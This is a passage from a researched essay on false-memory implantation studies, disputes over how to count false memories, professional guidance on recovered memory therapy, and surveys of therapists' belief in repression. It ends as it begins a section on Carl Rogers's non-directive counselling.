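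At the end of the second interview, before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered each event. Only 14% said they remembered being lost, and another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Participants whom the coders judged to have a false memory were also less willing to testify in court that the event had happened, rating their willingness at an average of 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for their true events.

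Murphy and colleagues then showed transcripts to 1,006 other people, who acted as a mock jury. In 39% of cases, these readers judged that the speaker remembered the false event. But they tended to believe what they read. Even when the speaker claimed neither to remember the event nor to believe in it, 58% of readers thought it had happened. Nobody had warned them that some stories were false. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, object that real jurors hear cross-examination and receive instructions about the burden of proof. Therapists usually hear a patient's new memory without either safeguard.

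### Eight studies under one scoring rule

Other researchers have used the same procedure with less common events. In one study that Loftus describes, the psychologist Ira Hyman and colleagues told students that they had spilled a bowl of punch on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody remembered this in the first interview, but 18% remembered something about it in the second and 25% in the third. One student, who had "no clue" at first, later recalled an outdoor wedding, running around, knocking something over and getting yelled at.

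Published rates of false memories in such studies range from 0% to 65%, partly because each team decided what counts as a false memory. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues therefore used the same criteria to score the final interviews of 423 people from eight studies in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (2016). The suggested events included a hot-air balloon ride, trouble with a teacher and the spilled punch.

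Raters checked each transcript for seven features: whether the person said they remembered the event, accepted the suggestion, added details to it, described mental images, told a coherent story, showed emotion, and avoided rejecting the event. A report counted as a false memory only if it showed at least moderate acceptance of the event, some imagery and some added detail. It did not count if the person ended by denying any memory of the event.

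Under this rule, 30.4% had a false memory. Another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not meet the standard for a memory. About 10% gave vivid descriptions but then said they did not remember the event, and the remaining 36% showed no sign of accepting it.

Some procedures were associated with higher rates of false memories. When the false story contained personal details, such as the name of a real teacher, 39.6% of participants formed a false memory, compared with 24% when it did not. The rate was 37.3% when researchers told people to imagine the event and 19% when they did not. Doctored photographs were associated with a slightly lower rate, perhaps because people who see a picture have less to imagine. Under the conditions most favourable to false memories, with personal details and imagination but no photograph, the rate was 46.1%, compared with 26.3% for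 all other participants. However, the 46.1% figure comes from only 89 people in three studies, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to these conditions, so the three studies may have had high rates for other reasons.

A simpler experiment by Loftus and colleagues better isolates the effect of imagination. Participants first rated how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, some of them briefly imagined a few of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with their hand. When everyone rated the list again, 24% of those who had imagined breaking the window had become more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who had not imagined it. Such ratings therefore drift even without any intervention, and most people who imagined the event did not become more confident.

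Scoboria and colleagues also had belief ratings for 116 of their participants. The average was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 8, and 28% gave the highest rating. People with a false memory did not believe in the event significantly more than people without one, but each category had so few participants that the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

### The argument over the count

Researchers have disputed the size of these percentages for years. In an earlier review, the British psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews averaged the results of published studies and concluded that no more than 15% of participants form false childhood memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) called it "dangerously misleading" to present such a number as an upper bound. They argued that the true figure was higher, and that false memories become richer and more common with each interview.

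Neither side could re-examine the original experiment, because Loftus and Pickrell's transcripts no longer exist. But Murphy and colleagues had published theirs. In a Scientific American article, *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin (2025) describe what they found in those transcripts.

They divided the false story into six elements: the participant was about five, was lost for a long time, cried, met an older woman who helped, got back to the family, and was in the shop the story named. They then checked which of these each participant recalled. Nobody recalled all six. Szojka and colleagues report that the 43 people with a supposed false memory explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 elements. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* reports that 30% of them recalled none with any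 confidence. Being lost was not explicitly remembered by 20% of those with a "full" memory and 60% of those with a "partial" one.

Half of the 43 also described something that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. They usually knew that this was not the suggested event. One said they didn't really remember the suggested event, but that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence". Andrews and Brewin removed people with such experiences, required a minimum number of core details, and took account of whether participants themselves claimed to remember the suggested event, which left five people.

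The same 123 participants therefore yield very different results, depending on the rule:

| Who counts | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who said that they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 81 | 66% |
| Everyone to whom the coders gave a full or partial memory | 43 | 35% |
| Everyone who said that they remembered it | 17 | 14% |
| Only those to whom the coders gave a full memory | 10 | 8% |
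| Only those left after Andrews and Brewin's exclusions | 5 | 4% |

Similarly, the scoring method affected the results of a study in which researchers tried to make students remember committing a crime. *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Crime*, a reanalysis of the study's transcripts, reproduced the published false-memory rate of 70% with the original scoring method, but found rates between 26% and 30% with methods that separated memories from beliefs.

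Defenders of the higher count object to the exclusions. In *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Kimberley Wade and colleagues argue that because people reconstruct their memories, we should expect a false one to contain fragments of real experience, general knowledge and guesswork. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice. Murphy and Greene also replied for the replication team in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025), whose subtitle mentions the challenges of "counting and classifying" false memories. The team had already reported in their original paper that the coders' judgements agreed poorly with what participants said about their own memories, and had recommended that future studies ask participants directly.

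Andrews and Brewin are right that someone who remembers only a kind old lady has not acquired a memory of an entire event. After their correction, the 35% looks too high. But excluding everyone with a similar real experience removes the people who have the most material for a false memory. Sara's false memory, if it was one, grew from a picture of herself on a sofa that may well have been real. It is also normal to recall only a few details of a real event. Nearly a third of the true events that Murphy's participants remembered in the second interview counted as partial memories, though for the false event the proportion was three quarters. The 4% is a reasonable estimate of how many people acquired a detailed memory that owed little to real experience, but a weaker guide to how often a suggestion changes what people think about their past.

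Both counts also depend on difficult judgements. Researchers measure agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Szojka and colleagues, who generally side with Andrews and Brewin, want at least 0.7 or 0.8. Murphy's coders reached 0.60 when judging memories, and Andrews and Brewin's fell as low as 0.49 on some details. Another team could follow either set of instructions and get a different count.

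### A parent's word and a therapist's

Many of Murphy's participants had good reason to believe the false story, since they remembered little about being five and thought the story came from a parent or another older relative who had been there. The other three stories from the same person were true. So the 52% who believed in the event without remembering it may have done so more because they trusted their families than because their memories were weak. A therapist who suspects that a patient has forgotten abuse did not witness the patient's childhood and has no such report to pass on. She infers the abuse from symptoms and relies on the patient's confidence in her training.

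Szojka and colleagues point to other differences. The researchers gave participants a complete plot, including how they had felt and how it ended, so participants had little left to invent. Their answers had no consequences, and they had no reason to suspect that a relative would mislead them. Getting lost is also a familiar story. In the study with a rate of 0%, the suggested event was an enema, though Scoboria and colleagues note that a sibling, not a trained researcher, conducted the interviews. Szojka and colleagues conclude that laboratory rates exaggerate the risk of false allegations, since abused children are reluctant to talk and investigators drop most cases before they reach court. These safeguards concern children and the legal system, and do little for an adult in private treatment with a therapist who expects to find abuse.

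In other ways, therapy can exert more pressure than an experiment. Murphy's participants had two interviews of 20 to 30 minutes with a stranger, while Sara saw Dr X for eight months. Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that a sizeable minority of American undergraduates already think they could have suffered abuse that they don't remember, and that researchers can make initially unlikely events seem more likely. Isabella's statistic about eating disorders may have made abuse seem more likely to Holly Ramona and her mother.

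The court cases also combined the two kinds of authority, since Sara first heard about abuse from social workers, and Holly from her mother, before they met their therapists.

None of these percentages measures the share of recovered memories that are false. Loftus wrote that planting memories in some people does not imply that every memory that follows a suggestion is false. Surveys of the general population measure only how common recovered memories are. Brewin cites one in which 5% of Americans reported recovering memories of abuse in therapy, and another in which 2.5% of French people did. The French respondents recovered them more often when they had raised the subject of repressed memories themselves than when the therapist had. This fits Brewin's view that therapy often gives people an opportunity to remember real events, but it also fits the retractors who came to therapy looking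 for an explanation.

### A clinician interprets a dream

To study the kind of authority a therapist has, researchers had to leave relatives out of their experiments. In 1999 Giuliana Mazzoni, Loftus and colleagues published experiments on how dream interpretation, a method used in recovered memory therapy, affects beliefs about early childhood.

The participants were students who had said that certain mildly traumatic events, such as being lost for a long time or feeling abandoned by their parents, had probably not happened to them before age three. Some described a recent dream to a clinician, who interpreted it as a sign that they had experienced such an event. A control group received no interpretation. When the students later rated the events again, most of those who had seen the clinician were more confident than before that the event had happened to them.

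The clinician had reached the conclusion before hearing the dream but presented it as something the dream had revealed, which is close to the reasoning behind recovered memory therapy. The students could not easily contradict it, because hardly anyone remembers life before three. Someone who is told that they got lost one afternoon at age twelve can at least search their memory and notice that the event is missing.

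The main result was a modest change in belief. A student who moves from "definitely did not happen" to "probably did not happen" has become more confident that the event happened but is still not convinced. The control group matters because people chosen for their low ratings tend to give somewhat higher ones the next time, even if nobody has said anything to them. The experiments still show that a professional who knows nothing about a person's childhood can change what that person believes about it in a single meeting.

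An explanation of this kind can also lead to apparent memories, as the psychologist Nicholas Spanos and his colleagues found in studies that Loftus summarises. The researchers led participants to believe that they had well-coordinated eye movements, probably because the hospital where they were born had hung coloured mobiles over the cribs. They then hypnotised half the participants to take them "back" to the day after their birth, and encouraged the other half to recreate the experience in imagination, without hypnosis. In the hypnosis group, 70% reported memories of infancy, compared with 95% in the imagination group. About half of each group remembered a mobile.

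Adults almost certainly cannot remember the day after they were born, so these memories were almost certainly false whether or not there had been a mobile. Of the people who reported them, 49% thought they were real and 16% thought they were fantasies. Spanos had told participants something flattering about themselves and what had caused it, and they came up with the images during the exercise that followed. He had not claimed to know anyone who had seen them in their cribs.

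### A computer reports a childhood illness

In 2005 Daniel Bernstein, Loftus and colleagues published experiments in which students completed questionnaires about food and later received a profile of their childhood experiences with it. The students were told that a computer had generated the profile from their answers, but the researchers had written it themselves. Among statements that would fit most children, they had included a false one, for example that the student had once felt ill after eating strawberry ice cream.

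In two of these experiments, 228 people received a false suggestion about a fattening food and 107 others served as controls. A minority came to believe that strawberry ice cream had made them ill as children, and they were more likely to say they would avoid it now. The same suggestion about chocolate chip cookies did not work. People eat cookies more often than strawberry ice cream, so the participants may have had too many pleasant memories of cookies to accept the claim.

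In these studies, participants rate how sure they are that the event happened and say whether they remember it, only believe it, or neither. More participants report a belief than a memory. Scoboria and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight such studies, with 1,369 participants, which found that once people believed firmly enough that the event had happened, also remembering it made no further difference to their behaviour.

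The evidence about behaviour has two weaknesses, though. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe a suggestion, so many of those who accepted that strawberry ice cream had made them ill may never have liked it much and may have been more willing to avoid it anyway. It is also easier to say on a questionnaire that one would avoid a food than to avoid it.

The computer-generated profile gave students no evidence about their childhood beyond their own questionnaire answers. It seemed credible because it appeared to be an analysis of those answers and because its other statements sounded right. The false claim did not have to come from someone who could claim to have been there, like Chris's brother at the mall, or from someone with professional training, like the clinician. We cannot rank the three sources by strength, because the experiments differed in their events, their measures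 and the time they took.

None of these experiments compared an interpretation with a plain question about the same event, so they do not show how much safer it is to ask. They do suggest that asking is of limited use once someone has supplied the answer. Murphy's interviewers mostly used open-ended questions such as "What happened after that?", which would be suitably restrained with a witness who had brought up the event herself. But their participants had already read a description of the event, and much of what they added was about a shopping trip that never took place.

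## What professional bodies told therapists to do

Between 1993 and 1998, five professional bodies in the United States and Britain advised their members on recovered memories, with little research to guide them. According to *Recovered and false memories* (Wright, Ost and French, 2006), there were only a couple of studies on creating memories of entire events when the British Psychological Society published its report in January 1995. Nobody knew what share of recovered memories was true, but the bodies still had to tell therapists what to do when a patient reported one and how to avoid producing one.

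### Who wrote the advice

The American Psychiatric Association, which represents doctors, issued a statement in 1993, and the American Medical Association took a position in 1994. Psychologists in the United States and Britain then tried to settle the matter by forming committees of both researchers and clinicians. The British Psychological Society appointed three of each, and they agreed on a text after ten months, though they had expected to finish in three.

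The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatrists' association, also appointed a working group of three researchers, including Elizabeth Loftus, and three clinicians. The group presented its report to the association's board in February 1996. All six members agreed that people can remember abuse after forgetting it for a long time, and can also form convincing memories of abuse that never happened. An Australian journal reprinted the report, *Final Conclusions of the APA Working Group* (1997), and noted that the members could not agree on many other issues.

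*Recovered Memories in Theory and Practice* (Davies, Morton and colleagues, 1998) criticised the American report for not telling clinicians how to avoid creating false memories. It blamed the lack of a shared account of how memory works. The researchers had accused the therapists of clinging to the idea of repression, while the therapists had relied on studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, which provide little evidence about memories that first appear in therapy. Three of its four authors had helped write the British report, so they were not impartial, but they admitted that neither committee had graded its evidence systematically.

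The Royal College of Psychiatrists in London set up its own group in 1995. The group's chairman, Brandon, writes in *Recovered memory* that the dispute in the United States had become so bitter that it seemed to be bringing psychiatry into disrepute. According to NZ Skeptics' *Recovering Memory Banned by Psychiatrists* (1998), the College's specialist sections failed to agree on the full report, so in 1997 the College published only the guidelines. Brandon and his colleagues published the report in April 1998.

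### Asking about abuse

In its guidelines, *Reported recovered memories of child sexual abuse*, the Royal College of Psychiatrists told psychiatrists that abuse a patient does not remember "cannot be diagnosed through a checklist of symptoms". The American Psychiatric Association agreed in a later position statement, *Therapies Focused on Memories of Childhood Physical and Sexual Abuse* (2000), which notes that researchers have found no set of symptoms specific to abuse. The American Psychological Association gave the public similar advice in *Questions and answers about memories of childhood abuse*. Any of these texts would have ruled out Marche Isabella's inference of abuse from eating disorders.

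Neither the College nor the American psychiatrists forbade therapists from asking patients about abuse, though some sceptics came close to saying they should not. The psychologist John Kihlstrom argued in 1996 that mistaken beliefs about abuse had become so common that a few probing questions and suggestive remarks from a therapist might be enough to start a patient towards false memories. Mollon, a psychotherapist who had served on the British working party, replied in *False memories* (1998) that on this view it would be malpractice to ask about a patient's childhood. He thought Kihlstrom was treating psychiatric patients as remarkably suggestible.

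But a therapist can ask the question without the suggestive remark, as Isabella could have done. Never asking also risks missing abuse, because children often do not disclose it unless someone asks them specifically, as Wright and colleagues point out.

Some questions that seem harmless can mislead. Therapists who suspected forgotten abuse sometimes asked patients whether there were periods of childhood they could not remember, and took any gaps as a sign of trauma. To test how reliable such answers are, Robert Belli and colleagues asked some people to recall 12 childhood events and others to recall four, then asked everyone how good their childhood memory was. Those who had recalled 12 events rated their memory as worse, although they had remembered three times as many. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding 12 events as evidence of a poor memory. A patient who has just struggled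 through a long series of questions about childhood may report a gap for the same reason.

### Hypnosis and similar techniques

The Royal College went furthest on technique. It advised psychiatrists to avoid any method of recovering memories based on an expectation of abuse the patient does not remember. Its examples were interviews under drugs, hypnosis, regression (taking patients "back" to an earlier age), guided imagery, "body memories", literal dream interpretation and journaling. The advice covers the amytal interview that convinced Holly Ramona, the barbiturate injections that JK received, and the kind of dream interpretation that Mazzoni and Loftus tested on students. The College objected to using these methods to recover memories, so a psychiatrist could still suggest a diary to a patient who slept badly.

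The College also ruled out "forceful or persuasive" interviewing and warned that patients respond to subtle suggestions, even unintended ones. NZ Skeptics reports that a psychiatrist who ignored the advice could eventually face a misconduct complaint to the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors.

The American psychiatrists' 1993 statement was milder. ICSA's *Psychiatric Association Statement*, a reprinted news report, quotes it at length. The psychiatrists warned that repeated questioning may lead people to report events that never occurred. On hypnosis and amytal, however, they advised only that doctors need special knowledge and experience to treat patients whose memories emerge during such interviews. Isabella and Rose could have claimed to have that knowledge and experience.

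The British psychologists' working party considered its position clear, but others read it differently. Its chairman, Morton, called the report "quite unequivocal" about the unreliability of hypnotic regression in *Theories which claim to recover lost memories are far from infallible*. Before the report appeared, the *Sunday Times* had reported from a leaked draft that psychologists endorsed a technique for recovering lost memories. After it appeared, a spokesman for the British False Memory Society, which represents accused families, complained that it gave credence to hypnotic regression, according to *Recovered memories of sex abuse 'usually true'* (Hunt, 1995).

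A survey that came with the report caused some of the confusion. Nine out of ten psychologists surveyed said that recovered memories are "sometimes or usually" essentially accurate. The *Sunday Times* took this as support for the therapy. Morton replied that the same psychologists evidently thought the memories could be inaccurate.

This advice also applied only to each body's members. The British Psychological Society could strike a chartered psychologist off its register, but Morton pointed out that people who called themselves therapists might not belong to any regulated body. Morton added that nobody controlled what some training organisations taught.

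### Judging the truth, and acting on it

In 1993, the American Psychiatric Association asked doctors to take an "empathic, non-judgmental, neutral stance" towards reported memories, and it repeated the phrase in 2000. A neutral stance means taking a report seriously without endorsing or denying that the event happened. When nobody can find evidence either way, the 2000 statement advises psychiatrists to help patients come to their own conclusions about the memory or adapt to not knowing. It also advises psychiatrists who appear as experts not to say publicly whether an uncorroborated new memory is accurate if their only basis is what they observed in psychotherapy.

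The American Medical Association put more weight on outside evidence. It said recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse were of "uncertain authenticity" and needed external verification, according to the Zur Institute, which runs courses for therapists.

The Royal College said that psychiatrists should normally explore their doubts about a recovered memory with the patient, especially if the patient planned to act on it outside therapy. But it accepted that a psychiatrist might legitimately leave a memory unquestioned as long as the patient kept it within therapy, though this risked "colluding with, and creating, a life history based upon a false belief". A psychiatrist could cite these guidelines for raising doubts early or for never raising them.

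The College told psychiatrists not to require confrontation, and said they should rarely discourage or forbid contact with the alleged abuser or the family. They should help the patient think through the consequences and encourage a search for corroboration. Once the patient had made the accusation outside the consulting room, the treatment team could rarely justify refusing to meet the family. If the alleged abuser still had contact with children at risk, the psychiatrist had to consider informing social services. Brandon also urged psychiatrists to interview an independent informant wherever possible, as ordinary good practice.

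The American psychiatrists had warned in 1993 against pressing patients to believe in events that may not have occurred, or to make important decisions too early because of them. The College wanted the doctor to help the patient decide. Mollon was firmer, and told his own patients in advance, in a leaflet, that it was "most unwise" to take action against anyone solely because of a memory recovered in therapy. Davies and colleagues describe his patient guidelines as closely based on the British psychologists' report.

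The people treating Holly Ramona were wrong, by the standards of all these texts, to assure her that what she had said under amytal was true. A neutral therapist would have treated her doubts as reasonable, and a psychiatrist following the Royal College's guidance would also have expressed doubts.

### Why neutral and not disbelieving

In 1993 the American Psychiatric Association rejected the idea that therapists should guard against suggestion by assuming that newly recovered memories of abuse are false, because disbelief was likely to cause patients more pain and make them less willing to seek treatment. Mollon cites a newspaper report of a woman who killed herself after a psychiatrist told her that her memories of abuse by her father were false memory syndrome, although her mother had corroborated her account.

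For years, another of Mollon's patients had seen images of herself as a child with a man on top of her. She hated her father, concluded that he must have been the man, and accused him. He denied it, and the family split. Some years later her sister told her that their grandfather had abused them both, and that she had seen it happen. All of this happened before the patient consulted a psychiatrist or psychotherapist. If the sister was right, the patient had been abused but had accused the wrong man, so a therapist would have been wrong either to confirm her accusation or to dismiss the abuse.

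The weight such cases deserve depends on how often people forget abuse. Linda Williams published the best-known evidence in 1994. In the 1970s, a hospital had examined girls aged 12 or younger after reports of sexual abuse. About 17 years later, Williams had interviewers ask 129 of them about their lives, including any sexual abuse in childhood, without revealing that the hospital had records of it. Among these women, 38% did not report the abuse that the hospital had recorded.

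The 38% who did not mention the recorded abuse had not necessarily forgotten it. Some had been too young at the time to form a lasting memory, and others may not have wanted to tell a stranger. About two thirds of the 38% told the interviewer about other abuse, so only 12% of all the women reported none. In a similar later study, described by Wright and colleagues, Gail Goodman and colleagues found that about 19% of people with documented abuse did not disclose it. They thought that reluctance explained much of this, and forgetting some of it.

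In the invented example from the discussion of symptoms, 22% of the people with a certain symptom had suffered abuse, and a denial lowered the probability of abuse to 12% if we guessed that half of the abused people would deny it. If 19% denied it, as in Goodman's study, the probability would fall to about 5%, and if 12% did, Williams's figure, it would fall to about 3%. So a therapist should not treat a patient's "no" as proof, but it is much better evidence than believers in repression allowed.

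Williams's and Goodman's studies show that people may fail to report real abuse, which is different from recovering a memory of it. Wright and colleagues say that proving a true recovered memory requires showing that the event happened, that the person could not remember it for some time afterwards, and that the person did not learn about it from another source.

It is hard to prove that someone could not remember an event. Harald Merckelbach and colleagues had people recall childhood events, then asked them either an hour or two days later whether they had thought about those events recently. Many said they had not thought about them for years. People who reported recovered memories of abuse made this mistake more often than people who had always remembered their abuse. Some people who report recovered memories may therefore have remembered the abuse from time to time and forgotten doing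 so.

Some individual cases are still persuasive. Ross Cheit, a political scientist, suddenly remembered that a man had abused him at a summer camp 24 years earlier, and he has a tape of the man confessing. By 2005 Cheit had collected 101 cases that he regarded as corroborated. Wright and colleagues consider his standards too loose, partly because he did not require evidence that the person had ever forgotten the abuse.

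### Corroboration inside and outside therapy

In 2007, Elke Geraerts and colleagues compared three groups among 128 people who said they had been sexually abused as children. Of these, 71 had always remembered the abuse, 41 had recovered the memory outside therapy and 16 had recovered it in therapy. Interviewers who did not know which group a person belonged to then looked for corroboration. They accepted a confession from the abuser, a report from another of the abuser's victims, or confirmation from someone who had learned of the abuse soon after it happened.

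The researchers found corroboration for 45% of the continuous memories, which people had never lost, 37% of those recovered outside therapy and none of those recovered in therapy. This is good evidence against dismissing all recovered memories, because those recovered outside therapy were corroborated almost as often as the continuous ones. It also suggests that the setting in which a memory returns matters. But only 16 people had recovered their memories in therapy, so a result of none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. A lack of corroboration also does not make a memory false, since more than half of the continuous memories lacked it too.

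For *Characteristics, context and consequences of memory recovery among adults in therapy* (1999), Bernice Andrews, Chris Brewin and several members of the British working party interviewed 108 British psychologists about 236 clients with recovered memories. The psychologists reported that 41% of the clients had found some corroboration. The rate was 32% for memories of sexual abuse alone. Most commonly, someone else had also reported abuse, or someone had confirmed the client's account.

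Memories were corroborated about as often when the psychologist had used a technique to aid recall before the first memory (38%) as when the psychologist had used no techniques at all (43%). This seems to contradict Geraerts, but the evidence is weaker because the psychologists were repeating what clients had told them, and had seen or heard the evidence themselves in only 11% of the corroborated cases. A client who was wrong about the abuse could also be wrong that a sister had confirmed it.

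In a much smaller study, Dalenberg's *Accuracy of Recovered Memory* (1996), 17 patients who had recovered memories in therapy helped search for evidence for and against those memories. The recovered memories proved about as accurate as the ones the patients had always had. So a memory recovered in therapy can be accurate, though 17 patients willing to investigate their own past are unlikely to be typical.

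In the interview study, clients who had confronted or broken with the alleged abuser had found corroboration more often (58%) than those who had not (33%). They may have waited for evidence before acting, or the confrontation may have led someone else in the family to speak. If the second explanation is right, advice against confrontation also makes it harder to learn the truth. Only 37% of clients whose alleged abuser was known and still alive had confronted that person or broken off contact.

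All this supports neutrality towards a patient's account, but the therapist need not think the account equally likely to be true or false. A memory that came back unprompted on a train deserves more credence than one that emerged in the tenth session of guided imagery. But the therapist has a stake in the second memory, which makes it harder for her to doubt. Isabella could not easily have doubted Holly's memories without doubting her own treatment.

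A therapist can also be too passive. Brewin and Andrews (2017), in *False memories of childhood abuse*, suspect that some less qualified therapists accept a client's mistaken interpretation because they offer only non-directive, supportive therapy. Brewin and Andrews have often found that clients questioned their own memories at some point but did not know how misleading memory can be. If a therapist offers only sympathy, such a client may take it as agreement. Mollon's leaflet provides this information before any particular memory is in dispute, explaining, for instance, that people normally remember little from before the age of four and that a false memory can be as vivid as a true one.

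### Did therapists change what they did?

Some therapists used the methods that these bodies warned against. In the most cited survey of the 1990s, 71% of American and British respondents had used at least one technique to help clients remember sexual abuse. Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* cites another survey, from 1995, which found that nearly a quarter of psychologists used suggestive methods to bring out supposedly buried memories.

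The British interviews suggest that the first figure exaggerates the problem. The psychologists had used techniques to aid recall with 42% of their clients who recovered memories. In 22% of all the cases, they had done so before the first memory appeared. In 16%, the client had also had no earlier memory of the abuse, so the psychologists were looking for something the client did not remember. About a third of the clients whose first memory the psychologists could date had recovered it before starting any therapy. These are the psychologists' own accounts, and people tend to remember their own conduct favorably.

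Clients' reports suggest that the practice later declined. In the American survey of recovered memories mentioned earlier, Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast questioned 2,326 adults and found that recovering memories in therapy, and discussing repressed abuse with a therapist, were more common in the 1990s than afterwards. In the French survey, discussions of repression peaked between 1995 and 1999 and were rarest between 2015 and 2018. The decline is consistent with therapists following the new advice, but lawsuits such as Gary Ramona's and a change in public mood could also have caused it.

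Patihis and Pendergrast also found that people were 20 times as likely to recover a memory if their therapist had discussed the possibility of repressed memories. Brewin objects that the survey did not establish who raised the subject or whether the discussion came before the memory. People who recover a memory in therapy will naturally discuss with the therapist why they had not remembered it before, so some of the difference would appear even if no therapist had suggested anything. Among those who reported recovering memories, 74% mentioned emotional abuse and 42% sexual abuse. Some of those who mentioned emotional abuse may have come to see a parent's behaviour as abusive without recovering a memory.

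### Surveys of therapists' beliefs

Therapists' beliefs seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In a 2019 critique of repression, Otgaar and colleagues combined surveys from several countries and found that 61% of clinical psychologists believed in repressed memories in the 1990s, compared with 76% in surveys since 2010.

This comparison is shakier than it looks. The individual results in their paper add up to the totals as follows:

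| Surveys | Respondents | Believed in repression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s, all | 1,187 | 719 | 61% |
| 1990s, without Yapko's survey | 318 | 206 | 65% |
| Since 2010, all | about 2,090 | 1,586 | 76% |
| Since 2010, without EMDR practitioners | about 1,600 | 1,129 | 71% |

Nearly three quarters of the earlier respondents came from Yapko's survey. The later respondents include Dutch practitioners of EMDR, the eye-movement treatment used with Sara, and 93% of these practitioners thought that access to traumatic memories can be blocked. Without these two groups, the rise is about six percentage points instead of 15. The surveys also used different questions. Yapko's statement was about events known to have happened, while a Norwegian survey included a question about whether memories that adults recover in psychotherapy are real. The surveys show that belief in repression is common,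 but they are poor evidence that it has grown.

The same people can answer very differently when a question is worded differently. Of the British psychologists interviewed in the 1990s, 47% had answered no when a questionnaire asked whether false memories of repeated abuse were possible. When given more options, only 15% ruled them out, and 73% thought them possible but unlikely. Brewin and Andrews add that the three surveys of therapists published between 2000 and 2017 had response rates of 17% or less, so they may mostly have reached people with strong views.

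### Brewin and Otgaar on repression

Brewin's main objection to Otgaar and colleagues, in a 2020 reply, is that they were attacking a theory hardly anyone holds. Survey answers can fail to distinguish unconscious repression from deliberate forgetting. In one survey, respondents were as likely to agree that people can "deliberately" block out traumatic experiences and later recover them as to agree with the usual statement about repression. Most surveys also omit the theory's claims about illness and recovery, the claims that would lead a therapist to look for memories.

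To find out who defends the full theory, Brewin searched for academic articles on recovered memory and mapped the 93 books and articles they cited most often. He then read the works that sceptics had accused of promoting repression. None clearly endorsed the unconscious version, and he found no source published after the early 1990s that supported digging for memories in therapy. The theory therefore has few defenders in the academic literature, but therapists also learn from workshops, supervisors and popular books, which a citation analysis would mostly miss.

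In a 2021 reply, Otgaar and colleagues re-examined the works Brewin had mapped and found that some authors supported ideas close to unconscious repression. They also pointed to newer surveys that asked explicitly about unconscious repression, in which many people still agreed with the idea. In 2019 they had already reported that about 70% of British clinical psychologists in one sample strongly endorsed the statement that the mind can "unconsciously" block out memories of traumatic events.

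Otgaar's argument about the surveys is stronger, because Brewin's objection does not apply to survey statements that contain the word "unconsciously". But agreeing with such a statement does not show that a therapist believes patients must recover the memories to get well, or acts on that belief. Brewin also notes that the therapy with the most recovered memories in the French survey was behaviour therapy, which has no concept of repression. Memories can therefore surface in therapy without a belief in repression.

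More recent surveys have begun to ask therapists what they do. Radcliffe and Patihis (2025) give the fullest summary in *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs in unconscious repression*. In an Italian survey of cognitive behavioural therapists and trainees, 83% agreed that the mind can unconsciously block memories of trauma. Half of those who answered a further question said they sometimes told patients that they might have memories of trauma they were unaware of. Therapists who did this more often also tended to have more patients who recovered new memories, with a correlation of about 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. The therapists may have raised the possibility because their patients were already recovering memories. But telling a patient she might have such memories is close to what Lynn Price Gondolf's and JK's therapists did, and the Royal College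 had warned in 1997 that patients respond even to subtle suggestions.

Radcliffe and Patihis surveyed 178 British mental health professionals, including 62 EMDR practitioners and 24 other trauma therapists. More than 78% believed in repression to some degree, and more than 84% believed in dissociative amnesia. Dissociative amnesia is an official diagnosis for people who cannot remember traumatic or stressful parts of their lives, but sceptics regard it as repression under a new name. The EMDR practitioners and other trauma therapists agreed with such ideas more than the other respondents did.

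"To some degree" includes people who only somewhat agree, and the sample is small. Radcliffe and Patihis also cite the conviction of Sara's therapist as recent evidence that such therapy creates false memories, although an appeal court had acquitted him almost two years before their paper appeared. Their survey supports only the narrower conclusion that many British therapists who work with trauma hold a belief that once led others to search for hidden abuse.

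### Later guidance and informed consent

Professional bodies have occasionally revised their advice. *Working with recovered memories* (Frankland and Cohen, 1999) introduced the British Psychological Society's draft of new guidelines, which the society published for comment that year. The American Psychiatric Association reaffirmed its 2000 statement in 2013.

Other proposals would give patients more information. *Standards for Informed Consent in Recovered Memory Therapy*, by Cannell, Hudson and Pope, discusses telling patients about the risk of false memories before treatment starts, as a surgeon explains the risks of an operation. It notes that former patients who sue their therapists often complain that nobody warned them. Steven Lynn and colleagues made a similar recommendation in response to Patihis and Pendergrast, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research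 From Clinical Psychological Science*.

If someone had warned Holly Ramona that amytal would make her more suggestible and could not show whether her images were true, she would have had little reason to ask for an amytal interview.

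## Carl Rogers's sessions and ELIZA: can a listener avoid leading?

About fifty years before professional bodies warned therapists against suggestion, the American psychologist Carl Rogers told counsellors to stop making suggestions altogether. In his approach, which he called non-directive and later client-centred, the client supplies the content and direction of the conversation. Rogers developed it for ordinary unhappiness, but it is still the most determined attempt by a therapist not to lead. He recorded his sessions, so other people could check whether he succeeded.

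### Rogers's method

In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to refrain from questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. This leaves mostly reflection, in which the counsellor puts into words the feeling the client has just expressed, and the client can accept the wording or correct it. *Transcripts of Carl Rogers' Therapy Sessions*, by Brodley and Lietaer, includes a 1951 session in which a client, Mr Bik, corrects a tentative reflection from Rogers, whereas Sara, in the Italian recordings, mostly said yes.

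Rogers justified this restraint by arguing that clients knew which worries they were ready to explore, would stop before a subject became too painful, and would reach more accurate insights than anyone could give them. Other therapists also said they trusted their patients, but Rogers compared these therapists to a mother who trusts her adolescent son to make his own decisions as long as she approves of them. He wanted his own counsellors to offer an acceptance that "involves neither approval nor disapproval".

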